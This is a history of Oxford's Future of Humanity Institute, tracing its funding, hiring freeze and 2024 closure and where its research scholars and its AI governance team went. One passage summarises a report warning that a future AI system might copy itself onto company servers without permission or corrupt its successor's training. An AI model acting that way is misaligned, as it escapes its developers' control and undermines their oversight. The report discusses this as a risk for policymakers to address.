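# Where researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute went: AI labs, government and policy bodies

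## The institute, its staff and why they left

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects, above all the disasters that could end them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and was its director until it closed. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, provided its first funding, which covered a handful of people for three years. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024, nearly nineteen years after it was founded. Its researchers had been leaving for several years by then. In its closing statement, FHI claimed that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". Former members do work in all of those places. How much credit FHI deserves for this depends first on who worked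 there, on what terms, and why they left.

FHI began by working mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning technologies that might improve people's memory or intelligence, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). By about 2010 its members had decided that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. They wrote about existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom began a book on such risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two researchers for technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Much of that work is now called AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. FHI added teams for biosecurity and for AI governance (the study and design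 of rules, institutions and company practices for AI) later in the decade. These newer subjects had obvious employers outside a university, unlike most of what a philosophy department does.

### Money and growth

In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg recalls that members took on less relevant projects to pay the bills, and that appointment panels with outside academics limited whom FHI could hire. Between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university created by Martin's gift. Another 20% came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers' shared catastrophe models could all fail together, and the last 20% came from private donors. The sums he lists from these sources total roughly £4.4 million over eleven years.

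FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence* was published. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, then became FHI's most important funder. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452 in general support, mostly for reserves and new hires. In July 2018 it awarded up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring, for work on advanced AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Sandberg puts the 2018 grant at £13.3 million, about three times his £4.4 million total.

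Open Philanthropy's investigator for that grant, which paid for FHI's largest expansion, was Nick Beckstead. He had been a research fellow at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. His earlier role makes Open Philanthropy's support less of an outside verdict on FHI's work.

Much of the money went towards people at the start of their careers. The grant was to launch a Research Scholars Programme, cover the programme's costs until 2021, and pay for up to eight graduate students, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI's staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. A floor plan from October 2019 shows the institute at what Sandberg calls "the point of maximal density".

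FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and, later, its refusal to allow them. So from 2018 on, permission to hire limited FHI's size more than money did. Funders kept offering more. In May 2020, months before hiring stopped, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £1,298,023 to recruit future research scholars.

### Who counts as an alumnus

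People had several kinds of tie to FHI, and biographies tend to blur them.

- Staff held university contracts. They included research fellows and also the operations team, some of whom joined in the research discussions and the writing of papers.
- Research scholars held two-year posts for early-career researchers. The scheme began in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt.
- Doctoral scholars were Oxford research students whose studies FHI funded. They belonged to other parts of the university, from law and engineering to clinical medicine and zoology. For the academic year 2021/22 the Future of Humanity Institute advertised up to six such scholarships.
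- Research associates were unpaid or part-time affiliates with a main job elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson, a professor in the United States, was one.
- Summer fellows and interns came for a short stay. Leopold Aschenbrenner was an intern when he and Philip Trammell modelled how economic growth interacts with existential risk.

Strictly speaking, FHI alumni are the people FHI employed or funded: staff, research scholars and doctoral scholars. Associates, summer fellows and interns had a much looser connection to the institute.

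Where the Future of Humanity Institute's early alumni went depends partly on whether research associates are counted. An old alumni page, undated but evidently written before 2014, lists seven people. Four were research fellows, and all went on to other academic posts: Rebecca Roache at Oxford, Rafaela Hillerbrand at Aachen and then Delft, Eric Mandelbaum at Yale, and Nicholas Shackel at Cardiff. The other three are listed separately as research associates: Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher; Peter Taylor, who had spent 25 years in the Lloyd's insurance market; and Jason Matheny, a technology forecaster who had worked on national security projects for the US government. If only the fellows are counted, every early alumnus on the page stayed in academia. Including the associates gives FHI early links to the City of London and Washington, though Taylor and Matheny had made their careers there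 independently of the institute.

### Contracts, spin-offs and the hiring freeze

Most people who took a job at FHI could expect to leave when their first contract ran out. Sandberg says that Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years, took chances on unusual candidates, and kept the ones who suited it. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of those given a job were offered an extension. This figure rests on his recollection alone and counts offers, not acceptances. He does not say whether it includes the research scholars, whose posts were fixed-term anyway.

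A rough estimate suggests that FHI's staff turned over quickly. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts of two or three years, and FHI had kept 30% of them, between nine and fourteen people would have left each year. The true number was probably lower, because a core of senior researchers stayed for much longer. Still, people were leaving steadily long before FHI was in any trouble.

The 30% figure also makes credit harder to assign. If the figure is right, FHI chose not to keep about 70% of its hires. An alumnus's later success may therefore show that FHI was willing to take a chance on people a more conventional department would have passed over, but may show little about how well FHI judged them once they arrived. Those who wanted to stay had few senior posts open to them. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from disciplines other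 than philosophy, which would have included most computer scientists and biologists. Ough points out in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that salaries also had to fit Oxford's pay structure.

FHI also deliberately handed topics to others. Its members looked for a neglected question, showed that progress was possible, drew others in, and moved on once the field could continue without them. The Amlin work on insurance models passed to another Oxford institute. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which jobs computers might take over grew into a separate programme at the Oxford Martin School.

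Sometimes staff left when their topic moved to a new organisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. The largest such move came in 2021, when the AI governance team became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The topic had matured, but that was only part of the reason for the move. Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed.

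Starting in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money and from hiring. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. The freeze affected FHI severely because its staff were on short contracts, so people kept leaving at the usual rate and nobody replaced them. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, partly because GovAI, which had been FHI's largest team, had left.

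The obstacles also affected individual projects. Jan Kulveit led COVID-19 forecasting at FHI during the first wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for a worldwide version that could warn of a second wave. Part of the money would have paid for outside software engineers. According to Ough, accepting it through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened. Leaving might have been the only way for an ambitious researcher in 2021 to continue the same work.

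### The closure

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the two sides give different reasons. The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute cites "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and every former staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were a deliberate attempt to stifle their work. The university told Ough in three sentences that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided on closure after such a review. Bostrom says officials told him that they lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Some of FHI's own people, however, criticised how it had dealt with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had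 put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg lists investing too little in university politics among FHI's failures. These admissions carry more weight than either official account because they come from people who valued the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, a comparable but more conventionally academic group, outlived FHI under the same faculty, which also counts against faculty hostility as the full explanation. In January 2023, an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light. The university suspended him during an investigation, concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, and later told him that the affair had played no part in the closure. It remains unclear whether the freeze was a reaction to FHI's conduct or would have come anyway, because the chair of the faculty declined to comment.

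The main departures, in order:

- 2012: Ó hÉigeartaigh helps to start the sister centre at Cambridge.
- 2020: the first research scholars reach the end of their two-year posts. The hiring freeze begins late in the year.
- 2021: GovAI becomes independent, and Cotton-Barratt resigns in August.
- June 2022: Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, leaves after five years. The faculty replaces her with a part-time administrator.
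- March 2024: the last staff learn that FHI is closing. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, hears it from a university IT worker who tells him he will have to return his computer.
- 16 April 2024: FHI closes.

### The state of the record

There seems to be no complete public list of FHI's alumni. The old alumni page stops about a decade before the institute closed. Timelines Wiki aims to list only research fellows and leaders, so it leaves out the scholars, students and operations staff. Its later entries are also unreliable. It dates an expansion of the Research Scholars Programme to September 2022, during the freeze, and Sandberg's final report to January 2024, although the report describes the closure that April.

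The history of the institute therefore rests mainly on two accounts, and neither is neutral. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, warns that his report is partial and incomplete. Tom Ough, a journalist, interviewed Bostrom and a number of former staff, saw Cotton-Barratt's letter, and put detailed questions to the university. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor. Both men name some destinations, but neither set out to trace everyone. Evidence about the rest has to come from employers' websites and personal ones, which favours people who became prominent and makes it very hard to find a former scholar who took an ordinary job and keeps no website.

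## The research scholars who finished in 2020

Ten people finished FHI's Research Scholars Programme in the autumn of 2020. FHI published what eight of them planned to do next; the other two kept their plans private. FHI wrote the list before anyone could know which scholars would become prominent. The group is small, but the list is the best available record of where one set of FHI's people went.

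### How the programme worked

Sandberg traces the programme to a problem with hiring. FHI got plenty of applicants for its jobs, but its members often found them too focused on narrow topics and not very interested in connecting their research with other people's. So FHI decided to train the researchers it wanted itself. Under Cotton-Barratt, the scholars chose their own topics for two years. FHI advertised around six salaried posts for October 2018 and ended up with nine scholars.

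In *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, Cotton-Barratt asked whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades, what we could learn from the development of nuclear weapons, and whether it would matter to us if intelligent aliens existed. Mentors would help scholars learn to judge what was worth working on. This kind of training is unusual, since doctoral students normally take a topic close to their supervisor's and learn to research it well.

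The scholars' freedom came with some structure, which Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, described in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in her replies to readers there. Scholars worked in six-week project cycles, had quarterly reviews, and took on one major project in their second year. They had an advisory board and, by default, something like a supervisor for each project. FHI also offered coaching.

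About 150 people applied in the first round and nine (6%) started. In the second round, about 250 applied and ten (4%) started. A few people turned down offers, so FHI accepted slightly more than these figures imply. Cotton-Barratt recalled, without checking, that just under half of the successful applicants were unknown to everyone on the selection committee, and that about half of the rest had spoken to him only once. That leaves roughly a quarter with closer ties. Max Daniel, one of the first nine, came from another organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He was surprised that he knew none of the other eight even moderately well.

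The low acceptance rate makes it harder to credit the programme with what its scholars did later. The nine people chosen from 150 applicants probably had other good options and would have done some of the same things anyway.

### What the scholars said about it

Hadshar's post consists mostly of answers from about 11 of the 19 scholars FHI had taken by August 2020. She was recruiting a third cohort at the time. She left out some questions, lightly edited some answers, and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. The complaints are more informative than the praise because a recruiter has little reason to exaggerate complaints.

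Nearly everyone praised the freedom the programme gave them. One scholar had been able to enter a new field with the support of money, colleagues and an institution, and called joining the programme the best career decision they could have made at the time. Several valued the people they met and the conversations over lunch. Another scholar was more ambivalent, and wrote that the programme had done more for their personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or their impact on the world.

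The freedom was also the main complaint. One scholar had trained in mathematics, where a supervisor had suggested the theorem to prove and a proof was either valid or it wasn't. At FHI they could use any method from any discipline, and often had no good way to tell whether a paper was sound or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace. Others missed being part of a close team, or wanted senior people in their own subject to learn from. One found the talks and seminars a drain on the first year. Another took time to get used to what they called the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", meaning the tendency to judge everything by its outcomes.

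One scholar complained of having few incentives to deal with anyone outside FHI, which is relevant to whether the programme prepared people for work in government or industry. The scholar had given fewer talks and gone to fewer conferences than in the previous two years at another organisation. When a reader asked whether the programme suited people interested in policy, Hadshar said that it could, but that most scholars did more academic work.

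Those who did work on policy got surprisingly close to governments, given how junior they were. Hadshar's examples include advising the British and Czech governments on COVID-19 and attending the Biological Weapons Convention. Carina Prunkl and Cassidy Nelson were in contact with policymakers while they were still scholars. In its update for January to March 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that Prunkl had spoken to the Mexican Senate about AI ethics and advised on Mexico's national AI strategy. Nelson was working with the British government, and her study of COVID-19 testing in the community was about to start.

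### Where the ten went

FHI announced the first destinations in an undated notice, *Next steps for departing research scholars*, almost certainly published in 2020. The first scholars started their two-year posts in October 2018. On 12 August 2020, Hadshar wrote that this cohort was finishing in the autumn and pointed readers to what its members had lined up, so FHI had probably published the notice by then.

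Ten people were leaving the programme, but only nine had started in October 2018, so at least one must have joined at another time. Three of the eight with public plans went straight into other jobs at FHI. In the table, a dash means that any later posts a scholar held are not covered here. Nelson's later posts belong with the history of FHI's biosecurity team.

| Scholar | First post or plan, 2020 | Later posts |
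|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, with a part-time master's in security studies at Georgetown | Policy research at three other organisations; independent researcher in July 2025 |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI | Researcher at Inria, the French computing research institute, in February 2026 |
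| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology research team, while finishing an Oxford doctorate | – |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | – |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme | – |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of an Oxford doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines, with funding from a British research council and DeepMind; FHI affiliate | – |
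| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | – |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | – |

This list is rather academic for a programme that people now associate with AI policy. Five of the eight stayed at Oxford University, three of them as FHI staff, and another went on to study economics. Acharya was the only one to take a job at a policy body, and Gooen was the only one who set out to run his own organisation. None of them joined an AI company, though DeepMind was helping to pay for Bajgar's doctorate.

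However, counting only those who joined a policy body understates how much policy work the group was doing. Nelson, for example, counts as FHI staff here, although she had spent part of that year working with the British government.

### Allowing for the two unknown destinations

Any percentage from this list has to allow for the two scholars who kept their plans private. For example, if 3 of the 8 known scholars had gone to policy bodies, the share of all ten would be between 30%, if neither of the other two did the same, and 50%, if both did. Dividing 3 by 8 gives 37.5%, but using that figure for all ten means assuming that the two resembled the eight. This assumption is weak because people often keep a new job quiet when they haven't signed anything yet or their employer prefers it, and both are more common in some lines of work.

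In general, if *k* of the eight known scholars went to some kind of destination, the share of all ten lies between *k*/10 and (*k* + 2)/10. The real counts give these ranges:

| First destination | Known scholars, out of 8 | Possible share of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Policy body | 1 | 10% to 30% |
| Job at FHI | 3 | 30% to 50% |
| Oxford University, including FHI | 5 | 50% to 70% |
| AI company | 0 | 0% to 20% |

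The destinations of two of the ten scholars are unknown. Even so, at least five of the ten stayed at Oxford and at most three went to policy bodies, so staying at Oxford was more common than going to a policy body. None of the eight scholars whose destinations are known went to an AI company, but one or both of the other two might have.

The group is so small that each person also changes the result by ten percentage points. If Acharya had taken his master's full-time, the range for policy bodies would have been 0% to 20%.

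### Two later careers

Before Acharya took his job at CSET in Washington, he had already spent a summer there as a research associate and co-written an analysis of the Chinese government's spending on AI research, according to his CSET alumni page. So FHI didn't introduce him to CSET, though it may have made him a stronger candidate.

After CSET he moved through several organisations that work on AI policy. His profile on The Org, a third-party directory, lists posts at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and RAND, an American research organisation. IAPS itself calls him one of its researchers in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a notice about a consensus paper on the dangers of advanced AI. The Org still shows him as a RAND fellow, but this is probably out of date, because he signed a July 2025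 report for IAPS as an independent researcher. A month later AI Frontiers, which published an article on the same subject, listed RAND among the places where he "has worked".

That report was *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, which Acharya wrote with Oscar Delaney. AI companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them, and Acharya and Delaney argue that security in this period is probably too weak to stop a well-resourced thief or saboteur. They also worry that a future system might copy itself onto company servers without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Among other things, they want the American government to know more about the systems companies run internally. Acharya later co-wrote *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research, for CSET, where he had held his first job after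 FHI.

Prunkl took the more academic route, but her work also brought her close to governments. By February 2026 she was at Inria and one of two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote it with an expert advisory panel that includes representatives of the United Kingdom, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United Nations. She also discussed the problem of testing AI in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up*. A system may solve hard mathematics problems and still fail at simple tasks, and tests before release often miss how it behaves in use.

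In the 2020 list, Prunkl's first job was at a university and Acharya's was in policy. By early 2026 both had written for policymakers about the risks of advanced AI. Their first jobs were a poor guide to this later work, although Prunkl's advice to Mexico in 2020 was perhaps a better one. These two careers are not enough to describe the group of ten, because they show only that somewhere between 20% and 100% of it was working on AI risk in 2025 or 2026.

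David Manheim, who worked with several of the scholars, predicted in an August 2020 comment on Hadshar's post that in five years alumni would see the programme as a prestigious line on a CV, especially for policy or academic jobs outside effective altruism. He also expected them to value the time it had given them and the network it had built. Hadshar replied that, with the first cohort only just finishing, the size of the benefit was "still quite uncertain". Prunkl's move to a new Oxford institute fits Manheim's prediction well enough, but Acharya's move to CSET fits it less well because he had been there before.

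### The scholars who came after

The 2020 list is also an unreliable guide to the scholars who finished later. FHI had taken on 19 scholars by that August, so about nine were still there when the ten left. Four had arrived in the first three months of 2020 and would have stayed into 2022 if they served two full years. FHI planned to take on eight more from the application round it opened that summer.

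Of the first eight scholars known to have left the programme, three moved to another job at FHI, the most common outcome. The hiring freeze that began in late 2020 made such moves much harder. Later scholars probably left for outside organisations more often than the first ones did, partly because FHI could no longer keep them.

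## Two centres for AI governance: GovAI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative

Most researchers left FHI one at a time as their contracts ended during the hiring freeze, but its AI governance team, GovAI, left together in 2021. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about as many as all of FHI had at its peak. Oxford University, which GovAI left, now has another research group on AI governance, the AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the Oxford Martin School. The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior research fellow at FHI until it closed, works there. More of FHI's old governance team is at GovAI than at AIGI.

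### From Yale to Oxford and out again

GovAI traces its history to a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale University in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, was a founding member of that group. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. A year later he founded GovAI, which succeeded both groups and was initially part of FHI. In early 2026, GovAI claimed ten years of history, counting from the Yale group.

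Sandberg reproduces a photograph from the programme's 2017 launch that shows nine people, including Dafoe, Garfinkel, Bostrom, Baobao Zhang and Jade Leung. Zhang is now a political scientist at Syracuse University. Leung is chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

Much of the early work was historical or conceptual. Dafoe published a research agenda for the field in 2018, and Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that disputed several common beliefs about its rivalry with the United States. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951, when governments considered putting nuclear weapons under international control. In GovAI's review of 2021, Garfinkel summarises their finding that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, though it can be "tenuous and cynical".

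Dafoe's chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company, set off the team's exit. Sandberg leaves this out of his explanation, which is that the team wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. Oxford told the team that Dafoe could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on a dual appointment. GovAI said in its announcement that it had chosen to become an independent nonprofit in response. It had already considered doing so, partly because the administrative burden would be much lower. By then, most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford base mattered less to them.

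The two accounts are compatible. Garfinkel wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, both of which the faculty had frozen at FHI. But DeepMind's job offer to Dafoe determined when GovAI left. If he had turned it down, GovAI might have stayed at Oxford for another year or two and shrunk along with the rest of FHI.

### Who moved and who came later

The announcement named five FHI people who would probably play a large part in the new organisation, if the university agreed: Ord, Garfinkel, Alexis Carlier, Toby Shevlane and Anne le Roux. All five had a role when GovAI relaunched. Markus Anderljung clearly belonged to the team before it left too, though the announcement did not name him. Garfinkel credits him, Carlier and le Roux in particular with getting GovAI out of Oxford. In February 2021, Anderljung published a paper with Dafoe and the FHI research scholar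 Carina Prunkl on a conference's requirement that AI researchers describe the wider effects of their work.

GovAI was only partly separate from FHI at first. When it relaunched, it described Garfinkel as both its acting director and a research fellow at FHI, where he still headed the AI governance team. The two organisations had offices in the same building.

The table separates people with ties to FHI from those who came to GovAI by another route. The latest positions come from GovAI's *Team* page in autumn 2026, with two exceptions. The information on Ord is from the start of 2026, and AIGI (2025) named Trager as its director in a November 2025 newsletter.

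| Person | Tie to FHI | Role at GovAI's relaunch, 2021 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded and led the AI governance programme | President | Google DeepMind; GovAI affiliate |
| Ben Garfinkel | Research fellow | Acting director | Executive director of GovAI |
| Markus Anderljung | Worked in the governance team before it left | Head of policy | Principal researcher at GovAI |
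| Toby Ord | Senior research fellow | Member of the advisory board | Senior researcher at AIGI |
| Toby Shevlane | One of the five FHI people in the announcement | Research fellow, about to start | Chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company; GovAI affiliate |
| Georg Arndt | Project manager | None | Chief of staff at GovAI |
| John Halstead | Co-wrote a 2017 report with FHI staff | None | Director of research at GovAI |
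| Robert Trager | Co-wrote a 2021 paper with Dafoe | Head of strategic modelling | Director of AIGI; international governance lead at GovAI |

The evidence here does not show that Halstead and Trager worked at FHI, only that they had co-authors there. Arndt is an FHI alumnus, although he did not move with the team.

At the relaunch, GovAI had a working team of nine, including Garfinkel but not Dafoe, who was an adviser. Four of the nine are still on staff: Garfinkel, Anderljung, Trager and Noemi Dreksler, who runs surveys. The four are now a small part of the organisation, which lists 60 people as staff or visiting researchers. GovAI had only about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025, so roughly half of the 60 must have arrived after FHI closed. Some of the newcomers may have spent time at FHI earlier in their careers, as Arndt did, but FHI's people are now more prominent in GovAI's leadership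 than among its staff and visiting researchers as a whole.

### Money and control

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became a separate legal body about three years later. In the meantime it had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status and handles the project's accounts. The first sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to a later GovAI notice, the trustees of Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several such projects, had authority over GovAI, although Garfinkel made the final decisions within it. GovAI calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization". It is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary.

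GovAI's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which had also paid for FHI's expansion. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, while FHI was under a fundraising freeze. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given it almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy was still funding GovAI in 2025, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors.

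GovAI spent $11.9 million (roughly £9 million) in 2025, all of it on AI governance and almost twice as much as the year before. About 60% went on staff, including short-term fellows, and about 20% on premises and equipment, including fitting out a new London office. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant offered FHI up to about £4.5 million a year, but FHI was unable to spend it all. The comparison seems to support Sandberg's complaint that Oxford's rules held FHI back, although funders' interest in AI has also grown greatly since 2018.

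Leaving the university raised a new worry about GovAI's independence. The original plan was for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement called this a severe conflict of interest, because a DeepMind employee would be helping to direct research on AI rules that can affect the share price of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that it wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority. It also said at the time that it took no money from private companies.

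Dafoe became GovAI's president, an advisory post, rather than its co-leader, and is now one of its 26 affiliates. In autumn 2026 GovAI's board had four directors, none of whom worked for an AI company: Ding, now at George Washington University; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, now at Cambridge; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of CSET in Washington. Ord was on the board at the start of 2026 but had left by the autumn.

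GovAI still has close links with the industry. Four of its affiliates work at Google DeepMind, AI companies hire people it has trained, and its researchers advise companies on their safety policies. They also criticise those policies. In a 2025 paper, Sophie Williams and colleagues at GovAI raised concerns about companies that allow themselves weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model. Such criticism is somewhat reassuring, but a conflict of interest can also influence which questions researchers decide not to study, and readers can't detect that from published papers.

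### A second training ground

FHI took on 19 research scholars in the first two years of its scholars' programme. GovAI hosted 81 people on three-month fellowships in 2025 alone, in two groups in London and its first in Washington. Garfinkel's foreword to the annual report gives 74, counting full-time participants. Fellows choose a research project, work on it under supervision, attend seminars and meet people in the field. GovAI also had 15 research scholars on one-year visiting posts that year. It planned to take about 100 fellows and 18 to 20 scholars in 2026.

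GovAI's one-year posts share a name with FHI's, and they offer scholars "freedom and support" to build expertise and contacts, much as FHI did. But GovAI's scholars work only on AI governance, and their posts last half as long. GovAI also supports secondments, temporary postings during which people keep their original jobs. In 2025 its staff went on secondment to places such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

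GovAI reports that applications for its fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and that the 2024 figure was more than a hundred times the 2021 figure. About one application in 220 led to a fellowship in 2025, compared with one applicant in 17 in the first round of FHI's scholars' programme. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because GovAI runs several rounds a year and one person may apply more than once.

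About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields. GovAI says its 2025 fellows went to places including AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. Its scholars have left for AISI, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks. GovAI says alumni have also founded organisations, including Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum, which brings together researchers from different countries.

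As with FHI's scholars, the 60% figure is hard to interpret because GovAI is selective, and it doesn't report what happened to the people it turned down. Some of its fellows also attend other programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including GovAI's, found that about a fifth had done at least one other. It covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which probably favours those who stayed in the field. Claire Dennis, for example, appears on the *Alumni outcomes* page of ERA, a fellowship programme for early-career researchers. She later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, so both programmes can reasonably list her as a success.

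Few of these people have a direct tie to FHI. It contributed to their training only indirectly, by housing and paying for the team that later trained them. GovAI's programmes grew fastest after GovAI left FHI.

### The European code and the problem of thresholds

Anderljung has taken part in policymaking more directly than most of FHI's former staff. He was seconded to Britain's Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on which he was first author, argued for safety standards for the most capable AI models and ways to enforce them. He then helped draft a European document intended to set out such standards in practice.

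The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. A code of practice, drafted in 2024 and 2025, explains how companies can meet those duties. Anderljung was a vice-chair for drafting the part on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Marta Ziosi, who leads AIGI's research on good practice in AI companies, also took part in the process.

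The code's third draft contained 16 commitments on safety and security. Researchers at AIGI compared each one with what leading companies had already promised voluntarily, using the companies' public documents. A commitment that repeats a voluntary promise changes a company's behaviour less, but the promise becomes harder to drop once the company relies on it to comply with a law. AIGI reported in its autumn newsletter that most of the major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the final code by November 2025.

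It is hard to judge how much of the code is Anderljung's doing. A vice-chair can shape a draft, but many people then argue over it, and GovAI does not credit him with any particular passage. GovAI says the code also drew on its research, and other GovAI staff advised the European Commission's research centre on which models and companies the Act covers. FHI's share of the credit is smaller still. It helped form the team Anderljung worked in, but he had been outside the institute for about three years when the drafting started.

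Codes and company policies of this kind usually depend on thresholds of capability or risk beyond which a developer has to take extra precautions. There is no agreed way to set these thresholds. Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, tried to do it for one danger in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score alone isn't enough to estimate how many people might die. Righetti combined test scores with historical cases, expert judgements and base rates to make that estimate.

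He imagined an AI system that enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That figure is an average, and most years would have no such epidemic. Dividing it by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic.

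Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates. All of them were very uncertain, and Righetti says good safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. The method is probably more useful than the numbers, because a regulator who thinks 12,000 expected deaths are too many can work backwards to the test result that should trigger precautions, and anyone who disagrees can point to the assumption they reject.

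Who should set thresholds is just as open a question. Jonas Freund of GovAI led a survey on it with the OECD, and Trager was a co-author. The experts surveyed broadly agreed that several groups should set thresholds together and that different purposes need different ones. They disagreed about how many thresholds to set and whether the amount of computing power used to train a model is a sensible trigger. Both GovAI and AIGI list the survey among their work.

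### The group inside the university

AIGI's director, Trager, joined GovAI's core team in 2021, after GovAI had left Oxford, so he came to AI governance research at Oxford through FHI's offshoot rather than FHI itself. He still holds a post at GovAI, and the two centres overlap in other ways. Miro Pluckebaum, a programme specialist at GovAI, helps AIGI with strategy, and GovAI fellows have worked on projects that AIGI proposed.

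AIGI is part of a university, which gives it resources that GovAI lacks, most importantly students. Seven doctoral students joined its programme in technical AI governance in 2025, and Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow, taught a new course on AI safety in Oxford's engineering department. GovAI's longest visiting post lasts one year, while an Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four. FHI had also paid for doctoral students, and AIGI comes closest to continuing that work.

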